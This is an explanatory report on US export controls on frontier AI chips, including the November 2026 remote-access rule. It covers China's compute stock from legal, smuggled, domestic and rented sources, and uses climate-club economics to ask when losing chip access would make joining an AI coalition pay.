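# What it costs a state to lose access to frontier AI chips

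## What AI chips do and how access to them has been restricted

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. A few firms in the United States and allied countries design and make the most capable ones. Nvidia, an American firm, is the leading designer, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures its chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the best AI chips to China and several other states.

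How much a state loses when it is cut off from frontier AI chips matters for trade policy and for proposals to form an international coalition on AI. If only members of such a coalition received chips, avoiding that loss would be one reason to join. Almost all estimates of the loss concern China. They rest on chip counts, black-market prices, engineering comparisons, economic models and the performance of Chinese AI systems. Understanding any of them requires some knowledge of the hardware and of what the United States prohibited at each date.

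### Training, inference and the parts of a chip

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications can run at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to render images, suit this work because they process many pieces of data simultaneously, as Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains.

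Arithmetic units can't calculate while they wait for data, so a fast chip also needs fast memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes two core components of an AI chip. The logic die, a piece of silicon, performs the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and moves them in and out of the logic die. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, and they place the stacks right beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires.

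Memory speed matters most in inference, which has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's entire prompt and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must read the model's parameters again for each token. Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the model uses all of them for every token. A chip whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to read them, so a single user can receive at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the maximum is 16. The two versions of the Ascend 950, the AI chip that the Chinese company Huawei is producing in 2026, have these memory speeds. Both versions have the same logic die, and Huawei designed the one with slower memory for prefill.

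Training needs fast links between chips as well. According to Epoch AI, training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips. Each chip does part of the calculation and has to exchange results with others before the next step can begin, so slow links leave the arithmetic units idle. Nvidia therefore connects 72 chips in one rack, where each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the rest. Between racks, the rate falls to 100 gigabytes a second. Inference also needs links when a model is too large for one chip's memory, and it needs many chips when many people use the model at once.

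### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is of little use. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in calculations with eight-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips: 1,070,000 of the Ascend 950 in its two versions and 430,000 of the older Ascend 910C. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 0.51 H100e. The 910C cannot calculate with eight-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at sixteen bits. It comes to about 0.77 H100e, higher than the newer chip partly because its logic dies are larger. Huawei's total is then roughly 870,000 H100e, close to the 880,000 that Epoch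 AI reports from its full model. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 amount to 23 million H100e.

The H100e unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, links or software. The two versions of the Ascend 950 therefore count the same, although one has two and a half times the memory speed of the other. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, so 100,000 of them count as only 15,000 H100e. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an inventory by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes it as arguably better than the H100 at serving inference. A total in H100e therefore understates what a stock of H20s can do for users. It probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, since Epoch AI judges that Huawei's immature software keeps them further below their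 peak speed than Nvidia's chips are.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad restrictions on access to AI chips on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The restrictions also cover chips made outside the United States, because US law extends to foreign products that depend on American technology.

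The 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic performance of the barred A100 and H100 but slower links, and Chinese customers could buy them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS restricted these chips too. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, meaning arithmetic performance relative to chip size, and widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to hinder resale. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

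BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published in December 2024, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component that Chinese designers needed for their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, and it expects that stock to run out only in 2026. A control can thus take two years to reduce output, and an estimate made in the meantime will miss part of its effect.

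In April 2025 the US government ended sales of the H20 to China, but in December President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and they require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia still could not sell China its later Blackwell chips. Even a US licence did not guarantee delivery, since China has set its own limits on imports.

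### The November 2026 rule on remote access

All these measures dealt with shipments. Remote access means using chips in somebody else's data centre, usually for rent, without receiving any hardware. BIS had once advised that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing to its user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2023 rule did forbid exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not spell out whether renting counted. As a result, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, which supplied Chinese companies with the computing power of chips they could not buy.

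BIS released a rule against remote access to GPUs in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a state under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

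TPP, the regulators' measure, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch calculated about 750, and *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats that figure. Either number is a small fraction of the chips needed to train a leading model. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced and has since repealed, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

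The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work across connected sites. It also covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS. The wording appears to let a Chinese firm rent amounts below the threshold from several unconnected data centres. This would help more with inference than with training one large model, which needs its chips close together.

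Data centres that already served such companies on a large scale have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications for these licences and for new shipments case by case, according to The National Law Review (2026).

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted, meaning shipped on to a prohibited buyer. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this provision if the supplier files monthly reports, but they have no such exemption from the data centre provision.

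The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule's requirements. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited at least some of these rentals. Until courts, Congress or BIS settle the matter, nobody can say how much rented capacity Chinese firms will lose.

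### Four ways round the controls

A state under these controls can still obtain compute, or computing capacity, by four routes. ChinaTalk's inventory of Chinese compute includes all four, and none is negligible.

Chinese firms have legally bought the weaker chips described above, and they still use those they bought before each tightening of the restrictions. Smugglers bring in stronger ones, such as the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200. Nvidia does not maintain smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how much this limits their use in large clusters.

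Remote access has let Chinese companies use the newest hardware without smuggling it. ChinaTalk doubts that this works for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, because during training the chips constantly exchange results with each other inside the data centre, and the customer in China need not be part of that exchange. Chinese AI companies evidently valued remote access, since The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived.

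The boundary between renting chips and smuggling them is hard to police. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and provides computing power to Chinese customers. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US agencies are investigating whether the company also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

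The fourth route is domestic production, in which Huawei is the largest producer, but it has relied partly on foreign components. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese factories will have to make substitutes for both as stockpiles run down.

Exclusion from AI chips is therefore partial. China pays more for some of its compute, accepts worse hardware for some, and rents some that foreign regulators could cut off. An estimate of the loss from exclusion has to compare full access with what these four routes supply, since a comparison with no chips at all would exaggerate the loss. The estimate also needs a date, because a count of available chips from before November 2026 includes rented chips that Chinese firms may no longer be able to use, and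 one from before 2026 reflects a stock of foreign memory that Huawei will by now have largely used up.

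## When the loss of chips would make joining a coalition pay

A state cut off from AI chips only has reason to join a coalition that supplies them if it would lose more by going without chips than by being a member. Economists have studied the same choice in climate policy, where governments also want other states to accept costly obligations. Their work shows what to measure when estimating the loss from being cut off.

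### Nordhaus's climate club

A country that cuts its carbon emissions bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. Each government therefore does best by leaving the cuts to others, which economists call free-riding. To counter this, Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club whose members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying outside the club expensive, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods.

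Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region chooses what gives it the highest income after abatement costs, climate damage and the effects of tariffs. He combined four target prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a stable membership, in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

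| Target carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | about 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average, no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average, no stable membership |
| $100 | 10% | fewer than 15 |

A small tariff is enough to get countries to join when the obligation is modest, but at a target price of $100 a ton, even the highest tariff rate doesn't bring everyone in. The cost of the obligation rises steeply with the target price, while the cost of the tariff to an outsider doesn't rise. The penalty is also weaker when the club is small, because only members charge the tariff.

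Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club that already contains the other high-income countries and has a target carbon price of $25 a ton. Without a tariff, joining would cost it an extra $11.6 billion a year in abatement and avoid $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a 4% tariff, it would also avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses and gain $36.7 billion by charging the tariff to others, so joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off.

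The model covers a single period and assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus later extended the approach to many periods in *Climate Club Futures*. This extension matters for chips because the penalty may change quickly from year to year.

### Chips in place of the tariff

Some proposals for AI coalitions use access to chips to induce states to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition with much heavier obligations, whose members would limit the scale of AI training, restrict some AI research and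 accept monitoring of their chips. The paper lists export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs among the means of pressure.

A chip coalition could impose its full penalty with very few members, whereas a climate club has to be large before its tariff hurts non-members. Belfield considers the active participation of a small group sufficient because the firms that control the critical steps of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

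On the other hand, members earn nothing by withholding chips. In Nordhaus's American example, the tariff adds $52.3 billion to the incentive to join, but $36.7 billion of this comes from tariffs that the United States would charge others. The other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding a penalty, and a chip coalition can offer a new member only the equivalent of that part. In the example, that part alone would still exceed the $8.2 billion cost of joining, but the net gain from joining would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion.

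### The joining condition

Let V(C) be the yearly value to a state of an amount of compute C, after subtracting what the compute costs. C1 is the compute the state would hold with access to frontier chips, and C0 is what it holds without. The exclusion cost in a given year is

P = V(C1) − V(C0)

Let K be the yearly cost of the coalition's obligations. The state joins if the present value of P is greater than that of K. Present value is the sum over all the years the government considers, with later years counting for less.

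C0 is well above zero for China, which has domestic, smuggled, rented and legally imported chips. Since V subtracts costs, P also includes any premium the state pays for black-market chips.

A coalition might produce benefits, B, that nobody can keep from outsiders, such as a lower risk of AI accidents. A member receives V(C1) + B − K and an outsider receives V(C0) + B, so B cancels out when the government compares the two. The government can believe that the coalition makes the world much safer and still prefer to stay outside, which is the free-rider problem again.

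B cancels only if it is the same whether or not the state joins. In Nordhaus's example, American participation reduces climate damage to the United States by $3.4 billion, which counts in favour of joining. China's membership could likewise make an AI coalition considerably more effective, and China would enjoy part of the improvement. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the joining state's share of the improvement from K.

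Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give the general form of this condition. They study a powerful state that makes demands on a target state and threatens it with economic harm if it refuses. The target complies only if it is at least as well off complying as refusing, which they call its participation constraint. They define power as how much better off the target is without the threatened harm than with it, before any concessions. This difference, which corresponds to P, is the most the powerful state can demand.

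They also derive what a cut-off costs in a simple economy that buys many inputs:

loss = β / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the withheld goods, and β describes returns to scale in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. The formula applies when σ is above 1. If Ω is 5% and β is 1, the loss is about 5% of consumption when σ is 2, but only about 1% when σ is 6. An estimate of the chip loss therefore depends heavily on how easily the chips are assumed to be replaceable. The formula also measures the goods' importance by spending, which is doubtful for AI chips if much of their value lies in future technology.

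K needs as much care as P, though most of the available evidence concerns P. If a coalition limits AI training, a member cannot use its new chips for everything. An estimate should then either value C1 for its permitted uses only or count the forgone uses in K. Doing neither makes access look too attractive, and doing both counts the same loss twice.

### How the time horizon changes the answer

The cost of exclusion will change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that exclusion costs a state $10 billion in the first year and that this loss shrinks by 30% a year as domestic chips improve. Suppose also that meeting the coalition's obligations costs $5 billion a year, and that the government discounts future costs at 5% a year.

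The loss is then $7 billion in the second year, $4.9 billion in the third and $0.4 billion in the tenth. In present value, membership saves the state $21.1 billion over three years and costs it $14.3 billion. Over ten years, it saves $29.5 billion and costs $40.5 billion. Joining therefore pays if the state counts savings and costs over six years or less, but not over seven or more.

Even in the three-year result, the obligations outweigh the value of the chips by the third year, so a member that could leave freely would leave after two. A coalition that wanted ten years of compliance would have to bind its members at the outset, reduce the obligations over time or make access more valuable.

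Access could become more valuable even if the coalition does nothing, because frontier chips improve too. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, since each generation is soon outdated and developers have to keep buying to stay competitive. P shrinks only if domestic substitutes narrow the gap with frontier chips. How fast they do so depends on engineering, and could turn a good ten-year bargain into a bad one.

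The state also influences P. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) treats economic pressure as a bargaining problem in which power depends on the outside option, meaning what a party can get without a deal. A government that subsidises its own chip industry improves its outside option. Clayton and colleagues show that firms which expect a cut-off move production home in advance, which weakens the threat before anyone carries it out. Membership might have the opposite effect. If a member buys foreign chips and its own chip firms lose their customers, a later expulsion will hurt it more. A cautious government would add that risk to K.

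### The compute gap, the suppliers' loss and the coalition's gain

The exclusion cost compares China's position with and without free access to chips, but public debate often measures China's loss by its compute gap with the United States. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. With free access, China might hold only 4 million, because it lacked the data centres, capital or customers to use more. Its exclusion cost would then be V(4 million) − V(2 million), and the controls would account for only 2 million of the 8 million gap.

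A state that loses half its chips would also lose less than half of their total value if, as seems likely, it used the rest where they are worth most. This argument is weaker for training a leading model, which may be impossible below a certain scale.

A supplier's loss depends on whether demand for AI chips exceeds supply. If it does, Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere and lose little, while the excluded state loses everything it would have gained from using them. If supply is plentiful, Nvidia loses more. The size of this loss affects whether the coalition would carry out its threat. Clayton and colleagues point out that a seller may be tempted to back down when refusing to sell hurts its own economy. They add that a state which threatens many others has a reason to follow through, because it has a reputation to protect.

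Giving the excluded state access to chips would disadvantage its rivals. American controls aim mainly to limit China's ability to buy or build advanced AI chips, so selling China those chips in return for joining the coalition would partly defeat the controls' purpose. The United States might therefore refuse to make an offer that China would accept.

The coalition's gain from a new member depends on how much the other members value the new member's obligations. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) distinguishes this gain from the target's loss. Micro-Power is the greatest private cost a target will bear before it refuses, and Macro-Power is the value of the target's actions to the state that demands them. An inspection regime that costs a member $5 billion a year might be worth $50 billion to the coalition, or $1 billion. The member's choice doesn't depend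 on that value, but the coalition needs to know it before deciding what access to offer.

### Economic and strategic cost

The value of compute has an economic part, which is the output it helps produce. It also has a strategic part, which is the advantage it gives a state over its rivals in areas such as military power and intelligence. Clayton and colleagues allow for this by giving each country a separate term for aims such as national security, alongside the value of what its people consume. For chips, one can write

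V(C) = E(C) + S(C/R)

where E is the economic value, R is the compute of the main rival, and S is the value the government places on its position relative to that rival.

Suppose a state could match its rival's compute with access to frontier chips and would have half as much without it. Its companies might manage almost as well without access, because they could use slightly older AI models for most tasks. The economic cost would then be small, perhaps a tenth of a percent of output, or $20 billion a year in a $20 trillion economy. But if the rival's better systems could find weaknesses in military networks that the state's own systems missed, its government might pay several times that sum to avoid falling behind. The strategic cost could also grow while output stayed the same, because the rival's compute can rise without any change in the state's own.

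A large strategic loss may not make a state more willing to join, because a government that cares greatly about its position will also worry about letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or depending on a rival for chips. Those concerns belong in K and could outweigh the strategic benefit of access, especially if the rival leads the coalition. A coalition that limited its members' compute equally would be easier to accept in this respect, because it would also limit R.

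Economists can estimate the lost output in money, with wide margins of error. Strategic position has no market price, so the evidence of its value is indirect and comes from how far a state's AI systems lag behind its rival's and what its government has been willing to pay or concede to catch up.

### A blockade and a conditional offer

Existing controls have never offered China full access in return for joining anything. They operate as a blockade, so they can show what China loses by being excluded but not how it would respond to an offer. Clayton and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a threat, which must specify something the target can do to avoid the harm or obtain the benefit. Belfield contrasts the 2024 controls, which cut off all access to advanced chips, with his proposed agreement, which would give a state a way to regain access.

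Research on climate policy suggests that penalties achieve much more when a country can escape them by joining a coalition. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of what optimal carbon pricing worldwide could. Border taxes that a country can escape by joining a climate club would achieve 33 to 68%. These figures don't measure the effects of chip restrictions, but they suggest that the results of unconditional restrictions are a poor guide to what a conditional offer could achieve.

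The line between the two is less clear in practice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that American export controls already make access conditional, and that a rule withdrawn in May 2025 showed the United States was willing to tie market access to verifiable compliance. The licensing policy of January 2026 also sets conditions for sales to China, but these cover shipment volumes and who uses the chips. Because they don't require the Chinese government to change its own AI policy, they provide little evidence of which obligations it would accept.

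The loss itself can still be measured, because P depends on what the state could do with C1 and C0, not on why the chips are withheld. Economists estimate comparable losses before anyone makes an offer. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), for instance, simulates cutting off trade between countries in a model of the world's production network and uses the results to estimate each country's vulnerability. It then compares its estimates of power with the historical record of sanctions.

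Evidence from a blockade needs adjusting because the blockade itself changes C0. A government that expects to be shut out indefinitely will spend heavily on domestic chips, and its need for foreign ones will fall. States that still have access, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, may not have made this effort, so China's present loss could be a poor guide to how much they would lose if cut off. China has already done much of this spending, and a coalition bargaining with it would have to take its existing chip industry into account.

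## Counts of chips: how much computing power China has and lacks

Estimating China's exclusion cost starts with counting the chips it has. Analysts can't count chips that China never bought, so any estimate of the compute it would have with free access depends on assumptions about what Chinese companies would buy.

### What Chinese companies can use

In 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e from four sources.

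| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk calculates legal imports by multiplying Epoch AI's sales estimate for each chip model by that model's H100e value. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equal to only 224,000 H100e. They also bought 116,000 H800s in 2022 and 2023, each counted as one H100e.

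ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of the count because the sellers are listed companies whose accounts show much of their business in China. But *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts purchases of A800s and H800s at 790,000, against ChinaTalk's 238,000. If the two chips sold in the proportion ChinaTalk assumes, the higher figure would add about 360,000 H100e and raise legal imports well above the top of the stated range.

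The domestic figure comes mainly from company reports. Huawei's Ascend chips account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and chips from nine smaller designers make up the rest. Alibaba's chip unit has sold 470,000 chips, but they are so weak that they add only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk rates the sales counts as fairly certain and the conversion to H100e as less certain, because few outsiders have tested whether the chips reach their advertised speed.

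Rented compute is the largest part of the total and the least certain. ChinaTalk lists the foreign data centres known to serve Chinese companies, gives each a range of possible sizes, and adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones. It then estimates a range for the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds the values up. The biggest unknown is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

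The Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 such contracts to reach ChinaTalk's estimate.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated a maximum and a minimum for the figure instead. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those sold to China, those owned by companies that don't rent out chips, and those reserved for leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million H100e, the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. For the minimum, she added up reported rentals and got 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably near the minimum if the reports are accurate,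 which would make ChinaTalk's median about 50% too high.

ChinaTalk calculated its range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding the lower ends of the four estimates and then the upper ends. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range should be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Smuggled chips

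ChinaTalk's smuggling figure starts with an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk treats these as H100s and adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation. The simulation first produced 240,000, but ChinaTalk raised the minimum after US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting Nvidia chips worth about $2.5 billion.

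Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a user in China, Epoch AI estimates the trade at both points.

On the export side, it lists the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were heading for China, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that denies diverting any chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

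Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for false allegations and for shipments that never reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling it estimates is detected, with a median of about 25%, so each detected chip counts as about four. This share affects the result more than any other input, but Epoch AI has no direct evidence for it. It relies instead on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80%. The resulting export-side estimate is 530,000 H100e.

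On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import directly and gets 700,000 H100e. Averaging the two simulations gives the final estimate of 660,000.

Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes better chips. Its chip count is 23% higher (466,000 against 378,000), but its total in H100e is 47% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia Blackwells, each with more computing power than two H100s. The evidence favours this assumption. The Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most widely available chip on China's black market in mid-2025, and the missing Megaspeed chips seem to be mostly Blackwells.

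Using Epoch AI's figure would raise ChinaTalk's total to just over 3 million H100e. Both estimates may still be too low, because they rely on known cases and more keep appearing.

### Two checks on the total

In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from the workload of Chinese AI systems. Inference for chatbots, business software, video recommendation, surveillance and other uses requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly. Inference chips are in use only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 of them. Training takes another 298 million chip-hours a year, which ChinaTalk extrapolates from the 2.8 million hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, they need 128,000 chips.

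The minimum stock is therefore about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk divides this by 20%, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment, to get 2.8 million. The two articles' results were compared only after both were finished, and ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that the number is about right.

The match is weak evidence because ChinaTalk considers any share of chips in use from 10 to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle eight months a year, so on ChinaTalk's own assumptions, only about 271,000 H100e are in use on average. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

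Official Chinese statistics provide a better check on the part of the stock inside China. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) specifies that the figure is for 16-bit calculations. An H100 performs 0.99 PFLOPS at that precision, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100e. That is between ChinaTalk's totals for its three domestic categories, which are 1.8 million with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without them.

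This agreement is less reassuring because the official series is unsteady. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports 788 EFLOPS, or 788,000 PFLOPS, for the end of June 2025, so the total doubled in six months. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026.

China would have had to install about 800,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, after H20 sales had ended. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total for all domestic chips ever sold. More likely, the authorities began counting data centres they had missed, or companies switched on chips they had bought earlier. The same test in June 2025 would have suggested that China had half as much compute.

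### China's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. China's 2.8 million is about 14% of that, and the chips inside China are 9%. American companies have access to most of the rest, though some belongs to other countries.

China's position looks much stronger when chips are counted without adjusting for their computing power. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only about three to one. ChinaTalk's inventory includes about 4.4 million chips that Chinese companies bought legally from foreign or domestic suppliers, but together these have the computing power of only 1.4 million H100s.

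Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but his argument has some merit for work that divides easily among many chips.

CSIS objects to national totals for a different reason, arguing that China only needs to bring together enough chips for one developer to keep pace with the leading American ones. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips when CSIS wrote, and it judged that China could match those and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. On this view, China's disadvantage in total compute would matter little at first but become serious towards 2030, when CSIS expects a single leading model to require millions of chips.

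China's chips, however, are widely scattered. The official report for 2025 counts 42 clusters of 10,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes Chinese press reports of "fake" clusters of that size. Chips of different makes in different places are hard to combine for one training run. The national total is therefore a better measure of China's ability to serve users than of its ability to train a leading model.

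### What the November 2026 rule puts at risk

BIS did not say how much compute its rule on remote access would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk's count gives a rough estimate, with rented chips making up 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies. The share is 25% with ChinaTalk's lower figure for rentals, 50% with its upper figure, and 27% with King's minimum.

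Almost all of this capacity is probably above the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s per customer, because most of it is in large projects in Southeast Asia. The rule also covers data centres already in operation, so refusing licences would disrupt existing contracts. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The actual loss will be smaller if BIS grants many licences or if Chinese companies make good use of the exemption for recommendation systems and of rentals below the threshold.

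Losing the rented chips would hurt China more than their share of the total suggests, because they include the newest chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This is also evidence that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large-scale training, which ChinaTalk doubts.

### What exports would add each year

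Most of the world's AI chips are recent, so what China can buy in a single year greatly affects its position. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates how much compute the US and China would each acquire in 2026 under different export policies. IFP wrote it when the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's flagship B300 at about half the price. President Trump later declined to allow the sales.

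IFP measures chips in B300-equivalents, each worth about 3.8 H100e. It expects American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. Buyers in the United States get three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and buyers in partner countries get the rest. Without exports or smuggling to China, the United States acquires 5.17 million, or 31 times as many as China.

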